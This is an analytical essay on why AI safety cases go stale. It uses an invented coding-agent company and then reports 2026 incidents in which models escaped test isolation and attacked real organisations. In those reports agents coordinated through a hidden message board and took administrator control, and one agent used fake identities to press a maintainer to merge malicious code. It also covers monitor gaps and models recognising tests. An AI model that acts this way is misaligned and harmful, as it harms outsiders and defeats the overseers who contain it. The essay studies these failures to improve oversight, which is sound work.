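# Why safety assessments of AI projects fail to update when their assumptions break

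## What a safety assessment assumes, and how an assumption breaks

A safety assessment is an organisation's reasoned judgement that a system will not cause unacceptable harm when used as planned. The aviation and nuclear power industries have relied on such assessments for decades, and AI developers have recently begun writing them for their most capable models. An assessment is valid only if its assumptions are true, for instance that the system can do no more than testers measured, or that it runs where assessors expected. AI systems and their surroundings change fast, and organisations often keep relying on an assessment after one of its assumptions has stopped being true.

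The most explicit kind of safety assessment is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues attribute the later spread of safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which made engineers doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think well of them. The practice is new in AI, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

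### A coding agent at an invented company

Calder, an invented payments company, gives its engineers an AI coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it read code, edit it and run programs. Before the launch in January, Calder's safety team writes a safety case. Its top claim is that the agent cannot do serious damage to Calder's systems while engineers use it on one repository of code. The team argues that the agent lacks the ability to find and exploit a security flaw without help. As evidence, the team reports that the agent solved three of fifty break-in exercises on practice machines, under the limit of ten that the team had set beforehand. The head of engineering signs the safety case, and engineers start using the agent.

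This is an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed example for cyberattacks, built from claims (statements about the world), evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Calder's main step replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about exercises. The replacement is sound only if the exercises and test conditions are realistic. That requirement is an assumption, meaning a condition that the safety case takes as true and whose failure would remove support for its conclusion. Published templates contain many assumptions. Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for several of theirs, including the assumption that they have thought of every important way in which a test can understate a model's ability.

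A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if it stands, weakens a step in the safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they affect. If an engineer watches the agent break into a server, that rebuts the claim itself. If half the exercises crashed before the agent could start, that undermines the evidence. If the practice machines were much harder to attack than Calder's real ones, that undercuts the step from score to safety, even though the score is accurate. A failed assumption mostly undercuts that step, so every number in the document can remain correct.

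This also distinguishes a safety case from a test result or a risk rating. A result of "three out of fifty" remains true of January's agent even if the agent changes in March. A rating of "low risk" omits the reasons behind it, so a manager who reads it cannot tell which change should make her doubt it. A safety case includes its reasons, at least in principle, so a reader can ask which of them still hold.

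Calder's argument needs six assumptions:

1. Measured ability: the agent in use is no better at breaking into systems than the agent that the team tested.
2. Adequate testing effort: the testers tried hard enough to bring the ability out if the agent had it.
3. Same behaviour in tests as in use: the agent did not perform differently because it recognised the exercises as exercises.
4. Isolated test environment: the practice machines had no route to the internet or to Calder's live systems.
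5. Fixed permissions: the agent can read and change code in one repository and holds no passwords for anything else.
6. Training as described: the supplier trained the model in the way its documentation describes, with attack code filtered out of the data.

### How each assumption fails while the document stays the same

Engineers who work on autonomous vehicles contrast the "world as imagined" when they wrote the safety case with the "world as observed" in operation, and *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) uses both terms. At Calder, the observed world can differ from the imagined one without anyone opening the assessment file.

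The assumption that breaks most easily is that the system's abilities are still those the assessment measured. In March the supplier may swap in a better model under the same product name, or Calder's engineers may give the existing model a web browser and a script for retrying failed steps. Goemans and colleagues note that such additions can improve performance dramatically. Buhl and colleagues suggest writing a margin for improvement into the safety case. Their sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, and for extra training worth 10% of the original computation, after which the developer must prepare a new case. A margin helps less when the developer is trying to improve the very abilities it covers. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the combination of stealth and situational awareness needed to do severe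 harm covertly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that an AI developer actively works to build many of the abilities whose absence the argument depends on, and argues that the case should state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

The assumption about testing effort can fail because of events outside the company. Suppose that in April an independent researcher publishes a way of prompting the same model that quadruples its score on break-in exercises. Nothing has changed at Calder, so the agent already had this ability in January and the testers missed it. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch public leaderboards and technical forums for such advances, but they acknowledge that this monitoring is always imperfect because some people have reasons to keep improvements private.

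It is harder to judge whether a model behaves in tests as it does in use. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues could still treat deliberate underperformance as a hypothetical problem. Since then it has become clear that models can often tell a test from real work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The newest model in each commercial family did best. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of models' internal activity that showed signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

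However, a model can recognise a test without acting differently. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise a test, and did so by asking them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models state that they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. The evidence therefore shows that a routine model update can make a safe assumption uncertain, but not that Calder's third assumption is false. After such an update, Calder's team would need some evidence that recognising the test does not change the score.

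The practice machines can lose their isolation in an afternoon, for example when an infrastructure engineer opens a route to a software server to install updates. At the next quarterly retest, the agent has a way out, and the result can understate its ability. If it leaves the exercise and breaks into a live machine, it scores zero because it hasn't solved the exercise, and the low score is filed as evidence of inability. Internet access can also raise the score by letting the agent look up solutions, but that error would be on the side of caution. An agent may not need staff to open a route. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them during the company's own cybersecurity tests.

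An agent's permissions tend to grow in small steps. An engineer lets the agent read deployment logs to chase a bug. A month later a team lead, pleased with the results, lets it release minor fixes by itself. Both have the authority to do so, and neither has read the safety case. Safety engineers call this slow departure from the planned way of working practical drift. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how performance improves and no harm appears during such drift, even though parts of the safety argument have become invalid. Continued use of an agent may also change how employees behave. A worked safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), also set in an invented company, lists this as an open defeater and presents it as a question that more evidence could not settle.

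The assumption about training is unusual because it may never have been true. When the supplier discovers in May that a faulty filter let attack code into the training data a year earlier, only people's knowledge changes.

### The arithmetic of decay

None of these events is likely in a given week, but a safety case needs all of its assumptions at once. Suppose a somewhat larger case has ten, and each has a 3% chance of failing in any month, independently of the rest. (The 3% is there to show the arithmetic and comes from no measurement.) One assumption survives one month with probability 0.97. All ten survive six months with probability

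0.97^(10 × 6) = 0.97^60 ≈ 0.16.

The chance that the case is still intact falls below one half after roughly ten weeks and to about 16% after six months. Calder's six assumptions would have about a 33% chance (0.97^36) of all holding for six months. For ten assumptions to have a 95% chance of all holding that long, each would need a failure rate below 0.1% a month.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty even at a single point in time. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, they took a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components and calculated that being 95% sure of the whole requires being about 99.3% sure of each component. They thought that level of confidence would be extremely hard to reach for any of them.

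The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that failures are independent. Real failures have common causes. One model update in March can raise the agent's ability, make January's prompts a poor way of testing it, and improve its recognition of tests. If every failure comes from a single event that breaks all ten assumptions at once, the chance that everything holds after six months is 0.97^6, or 83%. If failures are instead spread out, so that a different assumption breaks each month, the chance can fall to zero. The same 3% monthly rate is compatible with anything in between. Clustered failures seem more realistic, and they keep the safety case intact for longer but break several assumptions together when it fails.

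The calculation also assumes a constant monthly rate, but the rate will vary if the supplier releases a new model every quarter. It also assumes that any failure invalidates the whole case, but a case that also relies on safeguards, such as a person who checks each change, can withstand defeaters that would invalidate an argument based on inability alone. Even if the case is invalidated, harm doesn't necessarily follow. In July, Calder can no longer rely on its January reasons for thinking its agent is harmless, though the agent may still be harmless.

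### Two delays

The arithmetic leaves out the possibility that an organisation notices a failed assumption and rewrites the case. How long the case stays wrong depends on two intervals. Detection delay is the time between an assumption failing and the organisation learning of it. Revision delay is the time from then until the organisation changes the assessment. If Calder's supplier swaps the model on 1 March, a security engineer spots the change in the release notes on 1 June, and the safety team rewrites the case on 1 September, each delay is about three months. The assumption about the faulty training filter was false from the outset, so its detection delay runs from the day Calder began to rely on it.

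The fragment that Barrett and colleagues analysed includes both delays. It requires the developer to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack within one day, update the safety case within five days of detection, and take the system offline within one more day. For illustration, they put their confidence in these commitments at 60%, 90% and 80%. The product is 43%, which fell to about 20% once they included doubts about the supporting steps. They note that the commitments are not really independent, because all of them may rely on the same budget and the same few people. Treating the delays separately is still useful, since a remedy for one may not shorten the other. Better monitoring would have alerted Calder to the new model in March, but it would not have made anyone rewrite the safety case.

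Leaving an assessment unchanged is also different from continuing the project. Calder can keep the agent running and revise the case, for example by taking back the release permission and adding a human check. OpenAI, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), reports pausing access to a model after internal use exposed failures that its tests had missed, and then building new tests. Calder could also switch the agent off but leave January's document unchanged in the files, where the next team could find it and copy its reasoning. Safety engineers call such documents "shelf-ware". The distinction affects what counts as evidence, because studies of why managers persist with failing projects measure whether they continue, and we can only infer from that whether they revised their assessments.

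Three explanations for the delays are worth testing. The first is that people defend what they approved. The head of engineering who signed the assessment in January may find reasons in June why the new model changes nothing. This best explains revision delay, since people can't explain away bad news until they have it. The second, simpler explanation is that nobody notices the change, which would explain detection delay but not revision delay. The third is that the company benefits from continuing. Calder's engineers ship code faster with the agent, and a proper review might take it away from them for a month. This also best explains revision delay, although a company that benefits from not knowing about a change may also look less hard for it. A change of staff would help to distinguish the first explanation from the third, because a new head of engineering would have the same delivery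 targets but no earlier approval to defend.

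## AI assessments whose assumptions failed in 2026

Calder is invented, but at least three of its six assumptions failed at real organisations in 2026: isolation of the test environment, adequate testing effort, and training as described. Most of the known cases come from cybersecurity tests that developers run before releasing a model. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Testers switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, to measure what it can do without them. Preventing harm then depends mostly on the test environment. After containment failed in its own tests, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that testing in this way is "safe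 only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

Outsiders have to infer most of the assumptions from such incident reports, which the organisations wrote afterwards and in one case substantially revised.

### Test machines that nobody knew were online

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own records on July 23, found signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The review covered 141,006 test runs. By July 24 Anthropic had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

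Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the machines online without either company knowing. No victims raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic concedes that checking every internet connection before the tests, or watching the logs as they ran, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

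Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts in the first scan, and the agent missed a set of runs that had also been online. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The isolation assumption had therefore been false for at least six months before Anthropic learned how far back the problem went.

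Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first pass for traces of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider scan found the same four incidents, all in tests that Irregular had built, and no others of similar severity.

Anthropic stopped the tests within hours but took about six weeks to correct its explanation of the incidents, which was itself an assessment that rested on a failed assumption. On July 30 it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's disposition to act as its developers intend. On this account, Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in an assessment that Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million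 transcripts*, dates to September 9. In the meantime, its researchers had restarted the models partway through the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real barely changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and says it should not have inferred so much about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements.

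The August 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models, would have been a natural place to record what the incidents had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, identifies no claim in the Risk Report that the company revised because of the incidents. It refers to the report only for its account of how Anthropic monitors its internal coding agents. It does say that better defences are more urgent than Anthropic had previously believed, which is evidence that the company changed its mind, but it leaves further detail to the next Risk Report.

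### Failed isolation that some staff had noticed

OpenAI's case is harder to date because different people in the company knew different things. The assumption was that agents in certain training runs and tests could not reach the internet or one another. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent left a message for other agents on May 12, and others soon joined in. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access around that time.

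On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test that were exchanging messages and using a shared service to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage. On July 5 responders took the service offline, having found after the outage that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs over two days and resumed the tests on July 7.

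The repaired isolation lasted about a day, and agents were back on the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Another alert on July 19 led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the communication meant. They repaired the immediate breach without reassessing whether the environment could contain these models.

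The date OpenAI learned that its assumption had failed depends on whose knowledge counts. If the team's observation in late May counts, detection took days and revision took nearly eight weeks. If only senior leaders' understanding counts, detection took about eight weeks and revision took days. The earlier date seems better, since by June 27 people whose job was to respond had also seen the problem and had let the test continue.

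The models had also changed. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, whereas one newer model often kept trying. A restriction that had been adequate for the earlier models could therefore become inadequate even if nobody changed it. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

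### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped some research use of its most capable models. On August 18 it announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) were still on hold. OpenAI attributed its stricter safeguards partly to the incident and partly to the abilities of Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It restarted the large run on August 28 under new security requirements. It had also set clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

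The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a research model gained limited internet access from a training environment that should have prevented it. The response was much faster this time, with monitoring raising an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers receiving it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI said it would not restart the affected run. It also paused training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its newest models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Fast detection doesn't guarantee a fast stop, and the kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

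In October, OpenAI stopped trying to filter internet access during frontier training and removed the access altogether, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and they found new paths to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. This suggests that an isolation claim needs repeated testing even after a thorough redesign.

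### An access rule that the models outgrew

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, routinely gave agents internet access in its cybersecurity tests so that they could download tools. It assumed that the agents would use this access only for the task.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes one exercise that staff ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The percentages overstate the number of independent failures, because most of the 19 recorded actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious episode, that agent used several invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious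 code, but the maintainer refused.

The behaviour began on July 25. A general security alarm exposed it on the morning of July 28, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. But the assumption had probably weakened well before July 25. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier generations of models, and it writes that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI doesn't say when it should have revisited the judgement, and perhaps nobody could, since no single event made it wrong.

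AISI also had a public warning from OpenAI's disclosure, which came four days before the first unsanctioned action at AISI, and Anthropic had stopped its own tests two days before. AISI already allowed its agents onto the internet, so news that models had broken out to reach it may have seemed less relevant. But the Hugging Face incident also showed that a model under test might attack outsiders once online.

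AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and it is building tools to monitor runs live. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that by early August AISI had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

### Testing and training that fell short of their description

The Anthropic incidents also undermined the assumption that the company had tested enough to detect severe misalignment. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged in its system card, a document that describes a model and its tests, that the model's behaviour was roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. It also put the overall risk from misalignment at its usual level, low. After the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that this testing had given no warning of misalignment so severe. The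 tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Anthropic has since built such an exercise, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models misbehaved in about 30%, but they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret. The Mythos 5 result is more informative because it matches what the model had done on the real internet. The gap in the tests, like Calder's undiscovered prompting method, had been there from the start.

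The evidence on models that recognise tests is weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that another model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. That figure also measures recognition, not a change in behaviour. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model made the opposite error by insisting that real systems were simulated. A safety case that considers only whether a model behaves better when it suspects a test would overlook this error.

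Developers often monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. They try not to reward or penalise that reasoning in training, because the model might learn to hide what it is doing. In 2026 Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the chain of thought. Anthropic does not say when this began. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for various faults.

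Even the improved checks did not always lead to action. Anthropic found cases in which its automated monitors had correctly flagged a flawed environment but human reviewers had dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in training longer than it should have.

According to a second-hand summary, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, OpenAI disclosed on May 7 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training. These included GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Instant, so the fault must have persisted through several releases. OpenAI reportedly saw no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor.

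### The delays compared

In the table, "failed" marks the first known consequence of the failure. A test machine may have been online for weeks before a model used the connection, so most detection delays are minimums. The revision delay ends at the first decision to stop relying on the assumption, which was usually a decision to halt a test rather than rewrite a document.

| Case | Assumption | Failed | Organisation learned | What it changed | Detection delay | Revision delay |
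|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Test machines have no internet access | April or earlier | July 23–24 | Stopped cybersecurity tests; now asks for an isolation check before each one | At least 12 weeks | Same day |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Same | January or earlier | August | Widened its search to 481 million transcripts | At least 6 months | None (tests already changed) |
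| Anthropic, testing of Mythos 5 | Pre-release tests would reveal severe misbehaviour | From the start | Between July 24 and September 9 | Added tests for the behaviour | Not stated | Under 7 weeks |
| Anthropic, training | Training leaves the chain of thought alone | Not stated | By April | Froze and rebuilt its training environments | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, May to July | Agents cannot reach the internet or one another | May 12 (messages), May 26 (internet) | Late May (one team) | Partial repair July 5–6; began stopping tests July 19 | About 2 weeks (messages), days (internet) | About 40 days to repair, 54 to stop |
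| OpenAI, after the repair | The repaired isolation holds | July 8 | July 19 | Stopped tests, then paused some training | 11 days | About a day |
| OpenAI, September | The training environment blocks the internet | September 20 or earlier | September 20 | Abandoned the run, paused, later removed internet access | 18 minutes from the incident | Same day |
| AISI | Agents use internet access only for the task | July 25 or earlier | July 28 | Stopped the runs; access now needs a justification | At least 3 days | 1 hour (runs), within a week (rule) |

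In most of the cases that can be dated, the organisation acted within about a day of learning of the failure, and the longer delay came before it found out. OpenAI's first failure is the large exception. Halting a test is a fairly easy revision, though. Anthropic took a day to stop testing and six weeks to replace its explanation of the incidents.

Some assessments did change quickly in 2026. On August 6, OpenAI concluded from a few days of new results that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Those results came from evaluations designed to measure such capabilities. The late-May observation reached a team at OpenAI but not the leaders who later handled the response. In April, Anthropic corrected a risk assessment three days after its date, which didn't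 require anyone to stop a project. The correction clarified that staff had tried to defeat only one key component of a monitoring system.

### How far the cases represent the industry

The failures extended beyond three organisations. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports Meta's disclosure in August that a model under development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its internet access. The same assumption about internet access failed at Anthropic, also with an outside tester involved. On the same day as AISI, a second testing organisation reported incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By August 19, every major AI lab had reported a recent cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI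 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

These reports are not independent. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR. An organisation that never searched would have nothing to disclose unless its victims told it about an incident, which it could not count on. The detection delays in the table are therefore probably shorter than those at organisations that did not look. Organisations may also be more likely to disclose the incidents that are hardest to keep quiet. Hugging Face, for example, had announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

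Anthropic's first scan found six offending runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122. These numbers don't establish a general failure rate, because the runs came from very different settings. AISI was running a single difficult exercise with open internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic searched a much more varied collection, and it considers cybersecurity tests unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles. The cases are therefore better evidence about how organisations handle failed assumptions in testing and training than about products in ordinary use.

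Most of what outsiders know about who learned what and when comes from the organisations themselves. They may not be legally required to disclose more. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting requirements may not cover the internal model that caused most of the damage. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, but it asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes both the team's observation in late May and the decision on June 27 to let the test continue.

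## First explanation: people defend what they approved

In two of the 2026 cases, people saw evidence of a problem and decided nothing had to change. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the alert of June 27, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. Outsiders don't know whether those people had themselves approved the test or the environments. If they had, their decisions could be examples of what psychologists call escalation of commitment, which means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing.

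Calder shows how this could keep an old assessment in place. If the head of engineering concedes in June that the supplier's new model has invalidated January's assessment, people may ask whether she should have signed it. The evidence is ambiguous, because the new model has done no harm and may be no better at attacking systems than the old one, and she decides how to interpret it. The assessment can stand without her lying or hiding anything, as long as she finds the reassuring interpretation slightly more convincing than a stranger would each time something changes.

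### Staw's experiment

Research on escalation goes back to *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. He asked roughly 240 undergraduates to play an executive at an invented company with falling earnings. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), which reused his materials, describes the task. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development and had to give it all to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The students read a short description of each division and ten years of its sales and earnings. About half of them chose a division and wrote a brief explanation of their choice. The others read that somebody else had already chosen.

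The story then jumped ahead five years. Some students learned that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other's losses had grown, and the rest learned the opposite. Every student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked.

Among the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves, those who received bad news put 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million, into the division they had picked, while those who received good news put in 46.0%, about $9.2 million. Students who had inherited the choice gave a failing division far less than those who had picked it. This second comparison is the more important one because both groups read about the same bad results and differed in who had made the earlier decision.

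Staw's experiment shows that having made a decision changes how people respond to later news about it, but not that their response is a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information to work out which division would earn more from the new money, so they could reasonably have defended choosing either. A struggling division may need the money more than one that has recovered.

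### Why people might persist

Staw's own explanation was self-justification. People want to think of themselves as competent, and evidence that their decision failed threatens that belief. By investing more, they can still hope to prove the decision right. If so, people should persist more when they made the original decision themselves, which is what Staw observed.

The same pattern could also arise without self-justification. Everyone who picked Consumer Products presumably thought it was the better prospect, but some of the students who inherited that choice would have picked Industrial Products. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) argued that this difference in preference can itself produce higher reinvestment. Calder's head of engineering may likewise stand by the safety case because she found it convincing in January and still does. Promising her that nobody will be blamed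 would ease a need to justify herself, but it wouldn't change a belief she sincerely holds.

Sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort that can't be recovered, could also keep people committed. People often let it influence their decisions, although economists advise ignoring it because only future costs and benefits depend on the choice. Across 98 measurements from research published between 1976 and 2013, money already spent clearly affected decisions on average. The effect was particularly strong among students and young people, so the many experiments on undergraduates may overstate it for experienced staff. However, familiarity with economic decisions did not reliably reduce it. Sunk cost is only one of several drivers of escalation in the meta-analysis (a statistical synthesis of earlier studies) by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012).

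Researchers distinguish between spending more to finish a project and using something already paid for. Calder's coding agent is mostly a case of the second once the company has bought the licences. In such cases, sunk cost affects decisions less as time passes. So if organisations kept their safety assessments because of sunk cost, they should find an old assessment easier to give up than a recent one.

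A third proposed mechanism is that people take more risks when they are trying to escape a loss. It comes from prospect theory, an account of risky choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a company has spent $5 million of a $10 million budget. Success would return exactly $10 million, so that the company breaks even, and failure would lose the full $10 million. Stopping now fixes the loss at $5 million. Judged by money alone, continuing makes sense only if the chance of success, p, is above 50%. Now suppose that a loss hurts in proportion to its square root (an arbitrary choice, to show the effect). The manager then prefers to continue when

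(1 − p) × √10 < √5, which means p > 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.29.

She would accept a 30% chance of success. A newcomer who counts gains and losses only from today would be risking $5 million to gain $5 million, and would want at least even odds. Prospect theory can therefore explain, without invoking pride, why the person who made the first decision is more likely to persist. At Calder, removing the agent for a month is a certain loss, while leaving it in place is a gamble that will probably turn out well. But the head of engineering could leave the agent in place and still revise the safety case, so prospect theory explains the continued use better than the failure to revise.

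People may also persist because they are close to finishing. Garland (1990) found that people's willingness to spend more rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent. But a project that has used $9 million of a $10 million budget may need only $1 million more, which is a sensible reason to continue. Many sunk-cost experiments did not separate money already spent from nearness to completion, and later work that varied them separately has cast doubt on how much sunk cost matters by itself. Nearness to completion could matter a great deal in the last week before a model's release, when one more approval would finish the job. It explains little after release, because a model in daily use is not approaching completion.

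### Biased judgement of evidence

Most escalation experiments measure how much money people commit, but a safety reviewer's main job is to weigh evidence. Some studies come closer to that. In questionnaire studies, people who had already spent money on a project gave it better odds of success than people who judged the same project but had spent nothing. Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) and Schoorman (1988) found a similar bias in performance reviews. People who had chosen a job applicant later rated that person's poor performance more favorably than people who had not made the choice.

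*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) distinguishes two ways people might protect an earlier decision. They could avoid looking for unwelcome information, or look for it and then give it too little weight. Researchers had long believed that people avoid it, mostly because of one experiment from 1987. In that experiment, people responsible for a failing investment asked for information about the project's past, whereas everyone else mostly asked about its prospects. Schultze and colleagues judged that a flaw in the materials made this result hard to interpret. They repeated the experiment with many more participants and then ran two improved versions. Responsible people did not search differently from others in any of the three experiments, and they showed no preference for information that supported their first decision.

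People who had made the first decision evaluated information with a bias towards reinvesting, both in the third experiment, where participants chose the information themselves, and in the fourth, where the experimenters supplied it. This bias accounted for only part of the extra money they put in. The fourth experiment also deliberately varied the information's quality, so it gives better evidence that the biased evaluation helped to cause the reinvestment rather than merely accompanying it.

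Schultze and colleagues suggest that people can easily check whether they have looked at both sides, by counting, but can't easily check whether they have given each side its proper weight. Edwards and Smith (1996) showed that unwelcome information attracts more attention, and people who examine something more closely find more wrong with it. They may not notice the resulting distortion at all.

Safety reviewers are very prone to this because finding faults in evidence is part of their work. Suppose Calder's team retests the new model in June and it solves twelve of the fifty break-in exercises, which is over the limit of ten. The reviewers examine the twelve successes and find that in three of them a file on the practice machine gave away the password. They remove those three, which lowers the score to nine, and January's conclusion stands. Each step is defensible, but nobody examines the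 thirty-eight failures, four of which happened because the practice machine crashed before the agent had finished. Nor did anyone look for leaked passwords or crashes in January, when the score of three was welcome. The reviewers have ordered the right test, read all its results and recorded every correction, and they are biased only in which results they chose to doubt.

An auditor who checked whether the team had looked for contrary evidence would find that it had. More monitoring would give the same people more evidence to explain away, so it matters who judges a result as well as who receives it.

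### Experiments that found no escalation

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in the Economics and Business Review (2021), translated his materials into Polish and recruited 425 people, mostly young adults. They excluded anyone who finished very quickly or very slowly, which left 365. Participants gave more money to divisions that had done well, and having made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. The study also did not find the key effect, in which people give extra money to their own failing choice (p = 0.70, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). Only 11% split the money equally, which suggests that most people were not just clicking through.

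Staw asked the students who chose a division to justify their choice in writing, but Białek and colleagues dropped this step in their Polish version. The change could matter because, if self-justification drives escalation, writing a justification might increase escalation. A safety case is a long written justification, so Staw's original version is the better model for a safety team.

The missing step probably can't explain the whole failure, because Armstrong and colleagues asked for written explanations and also found little escalation. They ran four experiments with 365 people, changing Staw's task to a decision about advertising or product design. All participants made the first choice themselves, as in the group where Staw had found the strongest effect. Some read results covering five years, and others read results covering five quarters.

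| Experiment | Decision | Period of results | Share reinvested after bad results | Share reinvested after good results |
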